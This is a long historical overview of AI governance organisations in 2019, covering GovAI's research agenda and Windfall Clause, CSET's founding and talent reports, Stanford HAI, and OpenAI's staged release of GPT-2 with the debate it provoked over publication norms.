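# AI governance organizations in 2019: CSET, Stanford HAI, GovAI, and the work on publication norms and AI principles

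## AI governance research at the start of 2019 and GovAI's growth at Oxford

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and norms by which people develop and use artificial intelligence. It includes laws and treaties, company policies, technical standards, and the politics behind them. The most closely related field is AI safety. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, Dafoe (2018) wrote that AI safety deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, while AI governance deals with the institutions and settings in which people build and use it.

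Few binding rules specific to AI existed at the start of 2019, so much early work in the field concerned soft law, meaning principles and guidelines that have influence but are not legally binding. Examples include a professional body's code of ethics and recommendations that governments endorse without passing a statute.

Many of the researchers in this history cared most about transformative AI, which GovAI's *About us* page of January 2019 defined as advanced AI whose long-term effects may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. The term came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and does not specify what kind of AI would have such effects. Muehlhauser pointed out in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that narrow software could qualify if the United States and Russia used it to automate parts of nuclear command and it set off an unintended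 war. Dafoe's agenda used a somewhat lower threshold, radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, because, he argued, the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people either.

### The field before 2019

At the start of 2019, a handful of groups were already working on AI governance. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had long studied the prospect of machines far more capable than people. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which worked on threats to human survival in general, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which worked on AI's social effects. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had come to AI from computer security. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, made research grants, largely with Elon Musk's money, and had published the Asilomar AI principles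 in 2017. The AI Now Institute at New York University studied harms from systems already in use. The Partnership on AI, whose members were companies, universities and civil society groups, ran working groups on subjects such as safety-critical AI and labor. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, did policy work alongside its technical research.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding this small field go back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky set them out under the criteria it used for any cause, which were importance, neglectedness and tractability. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and feared both deliberate misuse and accidents with systems that pursue badly specified goals. He saw that few people in the large field of AI research worked on these risks, and he wanted more institutions with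 real policy expertise to think through what governments and companies should do.

Tractability was the weakest part of the argument. Karnofsky conceded that the technology might be more than a century away and that work done now could easily prove futile. He answered that philanthropy is good at supporting the slow growth of fields and institutions, whose people may be useful later even if their early papers are not. This explains why the money went more to centers, scholarships and careers than to campaigns for particular laws. Readers who put the 20-year probability far lower than he did, or who doubt that expertise built early keeps its value, have little reason to accept the argument.

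Open Philanthropy also held back from campaigning because of what Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grantmaking, called "sign uncertainty". For many goals, such as tighter regulation in the US and Europe, the staff did not know whether success would help or harm. Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each. Open Philanthropy therefore funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, and Muehlhauser cited its grants to GovAI as the example. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen added in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the funder had knowingly backed groups that disagreed with one another about the risks.

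### GovAI and its research agenda

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) succeeded a Yale group started in 2016 and an Oxford program started in 2017. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded the center in 2018 as part of FHI, according to GovAI's history.

Dafoe's agenda, published that August, opens with a scenario in which a leading AI lab concludes that with a big push it could develop superhuman capabilities in strategic areas, such as cyber operations or persuasion, within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which capabilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe asks what the lab and governments should do, and what everyone would wish they had worked out beforehand. He defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation and for other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

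The agenda sorts the research into three clusters, which Dafoe explained by comparison with building a city. Work on the "technical landscape" is like studying the price and strength of steel. It covers how fast AI will progress, what inputs it needs, and whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one. "AI politics" covers the competing motives of firms, states and publics, like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. It includes when a state would take control of AI research and what could start or stop an international race. "Ideal governance" is like the city's master plan and covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate. In a slide presentation the next year, Dafoe (2019) listed a fourth part, policy, which translates long-term goals into near-term action.

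Four catastrophes motivate the agenda: totalitarian rule made durable by surveillance, war between great powers, AI systems that do not share human values, and a gradual loss of what people value as competition forces each actor to trade it for power. Dafoe treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and argued that good institutions could therefore greatly reduce them. Dafoe acknowledged that the selection was deliberate. The agenda is for readers who already prioritize extreme risks, many of them in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

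### GovAI in 2019

According to its 2019 annual report, GovAI had seven core researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators. That year it published one major report, nine academic papers and four op-eds. It also ran its first fellowship, a summer program for people entering the field, which drew more than 250 applicants for five places. GovAI also published annual reports for 2018 and 2020.

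| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Affiliates and collaborators | no figure given | 16 | 21 |
| Major reports | over 10 outputs of all kinds | 1 | 2 |
| Academic publications | (included above) | 9 | 15 |
| Fellows | no program yet | 5 | 7 |

The staff grew steadily, by two researchers a year. The rise in publications is partly due to how papers were counted. Six of the nine academic papers listed for 2019 were conference papers due to appear in February 2020, and five of those six are listed again for 2020. The fellowship accepted seven fellows in 2020 at a rate of about 5%, which implies roughly 140 applicants, well below the number in its first year.

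Money did not appear to be the main limit on GovAI's growth. FHI as a whole had recently won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and GovAI had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and a share of a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund for survey work.

In a 2019 op-ed, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risks, in which competition pushes even careful and well-meaning people into dangerous choices. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled conflicts in which both sides invest more, and found that in ground invasions and some cyberattacks, extra investment favors the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. Another team argued that export controls are, at best, a niche tool for keeping a national lead in AI. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about whether publishing AI research helps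 attackers or defenders, and Brian Tse, a policy affiliate, advised on cooperation with China. Outsiders knew GovAI best for two kinds of work, measurement (the survey) and institutional design (the Windfall Clause).

### The survey of American opinion

Baobao Zhang and Dafoe wanted to know what the public thought of AI before public opinion began to influence policy. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterward, and published the findings in January 2019. The data and code are public (Zhang and Dafoe 2019, *Appendix A*).

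According to GovAI's *Executive summary*, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Support was 57% among college graduates, compared with 29% among people with a high school education or less, and 47% among men, compared with 35% among women. These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. 50% of respondents expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and 49% in the US military, a difference too small to rank them. Technology companies ranked lower, with Facebook last.

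In the survey, 82% of respondents wanted robots or AI to be "carefully managed". This was the most quotable figure but the least informative, since few people would oppose careful management of a powerful technology, and respondents rated all thirteen governance problems in the survey as important. The answers on high-level machine intelligence are more informative. The survey defined this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and the median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Only 31% supported developing it, while 27% were opposed. It was expected to be good for humanity by 26% and bad by 34%, including 12% who thought it might be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction.

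Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment inside the survey, giving some respondents different messages before asking about military AI. A message about the dangers of an arms race with China slightly lowered support for military investment. A nationalist message had no effect, nor did one about AI's threat to humanity. The last result was awkward for researchers who worried about that threat, though one short text is a weak test of persuasion.

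Zhang and Dafoe called their results more suggestive than conclusive. Their survey was mainly useful as a baseline, but later polls have mostly asked different questions. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* in May and June 2026, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly and 1% said too slowly. These figures can't be compared directly with the 41% from 2018 because the question was different.

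### The Windfall Clause

The other project began with a principle in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In *The Windfall Clause*, a talk given in June 2019, O'Keefe (2019) described about a year's work on turning that principle into a contract. The full report followed in 2020.

A firm that signed the clause would bind itself to donate part of its profits if AI ever made those profits enormous. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set the mark for a windfall at about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

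- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product
- 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%
- 50% on anything above 10%

Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so Apple would have owed nothing. The small payments due before a true windfall have a legal purpose, because a firm that has been paying for years cannot easily claim that it never meant to be bound.

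Suppose a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% on the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies would have reason to agree, because a windfall is improbable enough to keep the expected cost low, and signing would immediately earn goodwill from employees, customers and governments. They also argued that US corporate law gives directors enough latitude to make such a promise.

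The main objection is that investors will prefer firms that have not promised away part of their profits, which would put the most public-spirited firm at a disadvantage in a race. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that this was a valid concern. Their best answer was to let firms donate shares instead of cash, so that a signatory could still raise capital by issuing new stock with a prior claim on profits. The beneficiaries would bear the cost, since new investors would be paid before them. Signing also costs little only while a windfall looks remote, so a firm that can see one coming has strong reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues were not very confident that firms should adopt the clause, and offered it mainly to start a discussion. GovAI later said its project had inspired the Partnership on AI's Shared Prosperity Initiative.

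### Shared staff

OpenAI helped pay for the Windfall Clause report, and by 2020 its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, worked there. Such overlap between organizations was normal in the field. GovAI's 2019 report lists Remco Zwetsloot under both GovAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that opened that year with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. It lists Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-2 language model, under both GovAI and OpenAI. Helen Toner of CSET had written with Zwetsloot and GovAI's Jeffrey Ding in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, and in 2019 both Toner and Ding testified to Congress about Chinese AI. GovAI's 2020 report lists Toner as an affiliate.

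The overlap extended to the funder. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, as well as Toner, Zwetsloot and Brundage, among others, for comments and related work. Affiliations can be loose, and none of this shows that one organization directed another. But agreement between GovAI, CSET and OpenAI in 2019 was weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected groups would have been. The overlap also makes output harder to count. For example, GovAI's annual report includes two CSET papers on the AI workforce as the work of an affiliate.

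### After Oxford

GovAI left the university in 2021. When it announced that it would become an independent nonprofit, it explained that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior post and Oxford had ruled out a dual appointment. Garfinkel took over as acting director, Toner joined a new advisory board, and the staff initially stayed in the same building.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on April 16, 2024. GovAI, which had left the university, could raise money and hire during the last years of the freeze. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry.

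In late November 2026 GovAI's Team page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and the board. A little under 30 of them held research posts, compared with 7 core researchers in 2019. Garfinkel is executive director, and the center, now a US charity with a British subsidiary, concentrates on security threats from general-purpose AI. Dafoe is at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, is chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI. Toner is interim head of CSET and sits on GovAI's board.

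## CSET at Georgetown, HAI at Stanford and other new university centers

CSET, at Georgetown University, had about 30 people within months of opening because it started with far more money than GovAI. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded the university $55 million over five years to start the think tank (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). In episode *#61* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2019) called this Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date and disclosed that Open Philanthropy also funded the podcast.

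Georgetown announced CSET on February 28, and Muehlhauser (2019) confirmed the funding the same day in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET planned to spend its first two years on AI and national security. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, said in a podcast interview that the founders had considered synthetic biology but thought a center at Johns Hopkins already covered it well. They also kept the option of dropping AI if interest faded, as it had with blockchain.

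### The founding team

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He had also worked in global health and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy valued his government experience, his attention to the risks of new technology, and their shared interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. Its view that officials respected Matheny came from confidential conversations, so outsiders can't check it.

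Most of the senior staff came from government and security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science at CSET, had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA. James Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate.

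Deep knowledge of machine learning was scarcer. In mid-2019 CSET was still trying to hire a full-time specialist, and it consulted two outside fellows at leading AI labs to catch technical mistakes. Its researchers worked in two teams, one that wrote the analysis and one that gathered data from published papers, investment records, job postings and résumés. Toner hypothesized that intelligence agencies had neglected such material because anyone could get it.

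### Why the funder backed CSET

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would ask governments to act on it more and more often. Large spending decisions or new regulations could then change how AI turned out, but in ways that depended on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Improving the advice officials received therefore seemed to Open Philanthropy a better investment than promoting a particular policy.

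Matheny, newly hired by Georgetown University, said in its *Q&A With Jason Matheny* that demand for analysis of AI policy had grown much faster than supply. Toner thought that officials with dozens of subjects to follow had trouble telling sound analysis from clichés. She expected CSET to be valuable because it had time to work out specific options, down to which visa rule to change, for people who didn't have that time. She did not expect it to produce brilliant new ideas.

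Finally, Open Philanthropy agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, that security officials often mistake technological superiority for security. A country that is ahead can still suffer an accident, start an arms race, or make a rival fear losing its weapons unless it strikes first. Advisers who understood this might keep the pursuit of a lead from making these outcomes more likely.

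This aim was in tension with how CSET chose its subjects. Toner said the center's topics came largely from policymakers' questions, and in 2019 those questions were mostly about competition with China. The first of Matheny's three research streams was scientific and industrial competitiveness. Answering officials' questions is a good way to get their attention, but it can also reinforce the habit of thinking about AI as a contest. CSET's early recommendations mostly avoided this problem because they argued that the US would stay ahead by remaining open.

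Open Philanthropy published its reservations with the grant. It thought the benefits and risks of advanced AI were so poorly understood that it might be too early to give useful advice. It also thought CSET might bring on heavy regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security, which could do harm. Finally, Open Philanthropy was relying heavily on Matheny, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

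### Toner's testimony

In June 2019 Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the risks of dealings with China. CSET had not yet published its main reports, but the questions the commissioners sent in advance were so close to its projects that Toner took many of the answers from colleagues' first and second drafts.

Toner's main point was that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a rocket. The US can restrict rocket technology because it is easy to identify what needs protecting and the engineers accept the need for secrecy. Neither condition holds for AI research. Researchers post nearly all their results online, and they would resist controls on their field. Under the rules on "deemed exports", even letting a foreign national work on a controlled technology in an American lab counts as exporting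 it. Toner argued that controls on AI would likely drive the best researchers to Canada, Britain or their home countries while the ideas spread anyway. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any policy proposal to see whether it still made sense.

The argument is strong for published research but weaker for hardware. Advanced chips are physical goods made in a few factories, and in October 2022 the US government restricted their sale to China. A single trained model or dataset is also easier to protect than a whole field, as Toner acknowledged.

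CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* records that Toner also made recommendations on immigration and technical standards. In a separate submission, CSET asked the US standards agency, NIST, to build a national facility for testing AI products and to develop standards for their safety and reliability. Of CSET's first-year work, this submission was the most closely related to the funder's worry about accidents.

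### The reports on AI talent

CSET's first major reports were about the AI workforce. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019), published in September, set out what researchers knew about the supply of AI workers and what they still needed to find out. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019) recommended creating new visa routes for students, workers and entrepreneurs, fixing the rules that made recruitment harder, and reviewing existing measures against technology theft.

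The most substantial study, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, came out on December 17, when Axios first reported it in *A threat to American AI talent* (2019). Remco Zwetsloot and his co-authors collected career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities, along with 43,000 immigration records. About 90% of the international graduates took a job in the US, and more than 80% stayed at least five years. The rates were above 90% for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75% for Europeans. They found no sign of a recent decline, although many people believed there had been one.

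The study also found that few of the international graduates moved to China, contrary to a common fear. Fewer than a fifth left the US within five years, and fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China, which works out to under 4% of the graduates. Most of those who left went to US allies and partners such as Britain, Canada and Singapore.

Zwetsloot's team nevertheless warned that the US could lose this advantage. Waits for permanent residence were growing, and by one estimate an Indian graduate sponsored in 2019 would wait about 50 years. Other countries were recruiting harder, and America's share of funding deals for AI startups had fallen from over 70% in 2013 to 40% in 2018. These are reasonable grounds for concern about the future, but the data on what graduates had done so far showed that most stayed despite a frustrating immigration system.

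The retention figures also covered only a small part of the student population. American universities were producing about 3,000 international PhDs a year in AI-related fields and 44,000 master's graduates. No survey tracked where the master's graduates went, and the report recommended that the government start collecting that information.

### After Matheny

Matheny left CSET in 2021 to lead technology and national security policy at the White House, and Murdick took over the center. Matheny later became president of RAND, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Synthetic biotech, DARPA for intelligence and AI regulation*. Toner had named RAND's early Cold War work on nuclear deterrence as a model for CSET.

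Open Philanthropy had said that it would reconsider its support if Matheny left, but it gave more. It added $8 million in January 2021, when its grant page still named Matheny as leader, and $38.92 million over three years that August. With the original grant, this came to $101.92 million. CSET reported the August increase as $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 as more than $100 million. By then it had over 50 full-time staff and more than 120 reports, and former employees worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress. Matheny's departure was a loss for the center, but placing people in government was one of its two stated goals.

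The worry that advice would be premature was less serious than it seemed, at least for CSET's first subjects, because researchers can study visa rules and graduates' careers without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. But governments did not always take usable advice. In 2025 the US government announced plans to aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, close to the opposite of what CSET had recommended.

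In its first major recommendations, CSET called for looser immigration rules and better technical standards rather than heavy controls on AI. Toner argued against restricting research.

### Criticism of the funder's influence

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as biased algorithms. They also feared that the policies it favored, such as licenses for advanced models, would protect leading AI companies from competitors. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were there to push an agenda.

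Horizon's director was Zwetsloot, who had led CSET's talent research. The complaint about catastrophes fits CSET's 2019 work poorly, since most of it was about visas, standards and China. The complaint about dependence fits better, because one donor supplied nearly all of the center's initial money and had previously employed one of its senior staff. The Hewlett Foundation became a second funder in November 2019, but its *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* puts that grant at $2 million, for work on AI and cybersecurity.

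CSET's donors have since changed. CSET (2026) thanks Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls for gifts of over $1 million each in 2025, and lists Eric Schmidt, Apple, Nvidia and Danzig among the smaller donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is not listed, although money from its earlier grants may have lasted into that year. A broader group of donors makes CSET less reliant on any one of them, but technology companies have direct commercial interests in the policies it studies. CSET says it requires donors to respect its intellectual independence.

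Toner became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, succeeding Murdick, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET's current staff list, *Our Team*, gives her title without "interim". It has 56 names, or 49 without the non-resident fellows and affiliates, so CSET is about the size it was in 2021. Hannas, another member of the founding team, is also still there.

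### Stanford HAI

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) opened on March 18, 2019, with Bill Gates among the speakers. While CSET hired staff to advise policymakers on security, HAI brought together Stanford professors in fields from medicine to law and supported their research and teaching. Its directors were Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labeled images, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost.

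HAI adopted three principles: AI should draw on the depth and variety of human intelligence, it should enhance what people can do instead of replacing them, and concern for its effects on society should guide its development. Few people would have disagreed with them, but they worked better as research themes than as a policy position because they did not settle hard cases, such as what to do when replacing workers is cheaper than helping them.

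Much of the institute's support came from the technology industry. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, chaired its advisory council, which included Schmidt, the former head of Google. Hoffman and his wife, Michelle Yee, also funded a research grant program. Like CSET, HAI faced a question about its independence, in its case because it studied the industry in which its supporters had made their fortunes.

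The first public criticism of HAI was about its membership. HAI had said that the people who design AI should be broadly representative of humanity. Critics counted 121 faculty members on its website, of whom more than 100 appeared to be white and none appeared to be Black. HAI then added Juliana Bidadanure, a Black philosopher at Stanford, to the page. A count from photographs is imprecise, but the imbalance was large. HAI was likely to reproduce the university's own imbalance because it drew mainly on existing faculty.

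HAI's policy work in 2019 included an autumn conference on ethics and governance and, in December, a new edition of the AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics. The index reported that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2018, and that the time needed to train an image-recognition system on cloud computers had fallen from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019. Such figures gave officials a common set of facts, though they measured the pace of research more than its effects on people.

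Li and Etchemendy were more openly political in *We Need a National Vision for AI*, published that October. They asked the federal government to spend $120 billion over ten years on research, computing, education and new companies. Congress never adopted a program on that scale, but the idea of giving academics the computing power and data that only large companies could afford did make progress. Stanford campaigned for a national research cloud, and Congress ordered a task force, which included Li, to plan one. In 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024.

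### Toronto and Oxford

Two other universities announced institutes that year with money from wealthy donors. In March, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman gave the University of Toronto C$100 million for an innovation center and an institute on technology and society, whose first director was the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In June, Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million, mainly for a humanities building that would also house an Institute for Ethics in AI. The philosopher John Tasioulas became that institute's first director in 2020. Both gifts also paid for construction, so they can't be compared directly with CSET's $55 million.

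## OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and the release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, two weeks before Georgetown announced CSET, OpenAI introduced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. People in AI governance argued about that decision for the rest of the year.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model could continue an opening line for a page or more in a similar style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

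OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and a small version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it on new material and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. If the developer withholds the weights, others can still read about the method, but they have to pay to train their own model.

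### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse cheaply. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with OpenAI staff about the release decision. A senior employee recalled that the model worried many colleagues who tried it in 2018, and that some said OpenAI should not release it before the US midterm elections that November.

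Concern about misuse was only part of the reason for the decision, which the same employee called partly symbolic. Staff expected much stronger models within a few years and thought the field should get used to holding back releases while the stakes were low. OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before another lab released a similar model in the usual way. In January, Google researchers had already listed writing long, realistic articles among the possible uses of a related model.

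In the announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. But the press mostly repeated the part about danger. When the full model came out, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), though the phrase "too dangerous to release" had not appeared in OpenAI's announcement.

### The four releases

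In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a policy of "staged release", under which it would publish successively larger versions of GPT-2, with time between them to study the effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. The sizes below are the corrected ones; OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The credibility scores come from a survey by Cornell researchers that OpenAI reported in November.

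| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no figure given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

By May OpenAI had concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little. It released that version along with about 250,000 text samples from each model and setting, so that outsiders could study how to detect machine-written text. It also began sharing the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security.

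By August, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell, had shown people news articles and asked whether they were credible. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and picked some of them for the test, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72% therefore measures what GPT-2 could do with a human editor, and is little evidence of how credible readers would find unchecked text.

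The evidence on detection was discouraging too. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. The gap is larger than it looks because people wrote most of the text online. If 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would flag 9,500 of them, along with 49,500 human-written articles. About 84% of the flagged articles would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would drop to 9%.

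OpenAI said that the findings on readers made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still released the 774-million-parameter model, but withheld the largest one while groups at Cornell, Middlebury, Oregon and Texas studied credibility, extremist use, bias and detection.

OpenAI released the full model on November 5. It gave the Cornell scores as one reason, since readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model. The increase was just 0.19 points, partly because OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had already released. Compared with the model released in May, the increase was 0.84 points. When a lab judges each release only against the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one.

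Another reason was that OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had monitored online forums and seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This was reassuring about amateurs, but much weaker evidence about governments or professional propagandists, who have no reason to discuss their plans where a lab can read them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Meanwhile, the Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was feasible by retraining GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

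OpenAI's detector now caught about 95% of the full model's output, which was still not enough to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also published the detector, though it knew this would help people evade detection.

### Hype, openness and easy copying

Many machine learning researchers disliked the decision from the start. Helen Toner of CSET later recalled that they saw it as a deliberate attempt to attract media attention and a threat to academic openness. People in AI policy mostly supported it, even if they didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky.

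Zachary Lipton, a prominent critic, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy, according to *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019). Shevlane explains well why critics so readily accused OpenAI of hype. A lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming that it is new, and academics already resented the credit that industry labs got for small advances. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

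The charge of hype is hard to settle, because OpenAI openly wanted attention for the question of publication norms, and any attention it got looked like hype. The complaint about openness is better supported. Other researchers could not check results on a model they did not have, and OpenAI's partnerships helped only the groups it had chosen. The Brown University team that set out to rebuild GPT-2 tried several times, without success, to get details of the evaluation from OpenAI.

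OpenAI conceded in its first announcement that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. It argued that the delay would limit how many could do so at first and give everyone time to discuss the consequences. How much time OpenAI gained depended on what others did. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on broader grounds, as the only sustainable way to do AI research as systems become more powerful.

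### The people who copied GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. The company Hugging Face chose not to release a large version. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team published the code and gave the weights for the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, then released those weights publicly some months later.

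Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown, went further and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 later that summer. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that anyone with bad intentions could do the same, and that defenders needed the model to build detectors.

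The students' success showed that the delay could not stop a determined group with modest money. But they adapted Grover's published code, kept most of its settings, and ran it on computers that Google provided. Copying GPT-2 was cheap partly because another team had already published most of what they needed. That is as much a reason for labs to coordinate as it is to give up on delay. The students' dataset stayed in use longer than their model, and in 2023 people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

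Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained his own version of GPT-2 before them. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would release it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Toner says he was deliberately defying OpenAI's strategy. After talking with OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy decided not to release the model.

Leahy had no employer to restrain him and had broken no rule, so his reversal is good evidence that persuasion could work. But the arrangement was fragile, because OpenAI needed every capable group to agree and the Brown students did not. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model. Other labs had released larger language models by then, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last months of delay therefore served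 more to demonstrate staged release than to restrict access to large language models.

### The dinner and the Partnership on AI's project

In early March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI (PAI) held a dinner to try out a different approach, formal review before publication. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, complete with paper, code, training data and trained model. The examples included a system that made realistic video and one that found flaws in software.

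The guests asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, who could carry it out, and what people would lose by waiting. They doubted that a panel could keep a result secret permanently, since other labs would probably reach it within months or years and news might leak first. They thought it made more sense to ask what a delay was for, such as giving a few large companies time to prepare defenses. Many also thought that it was too late to review a project once the work was finished, and that projects were easier to change at the design stage.

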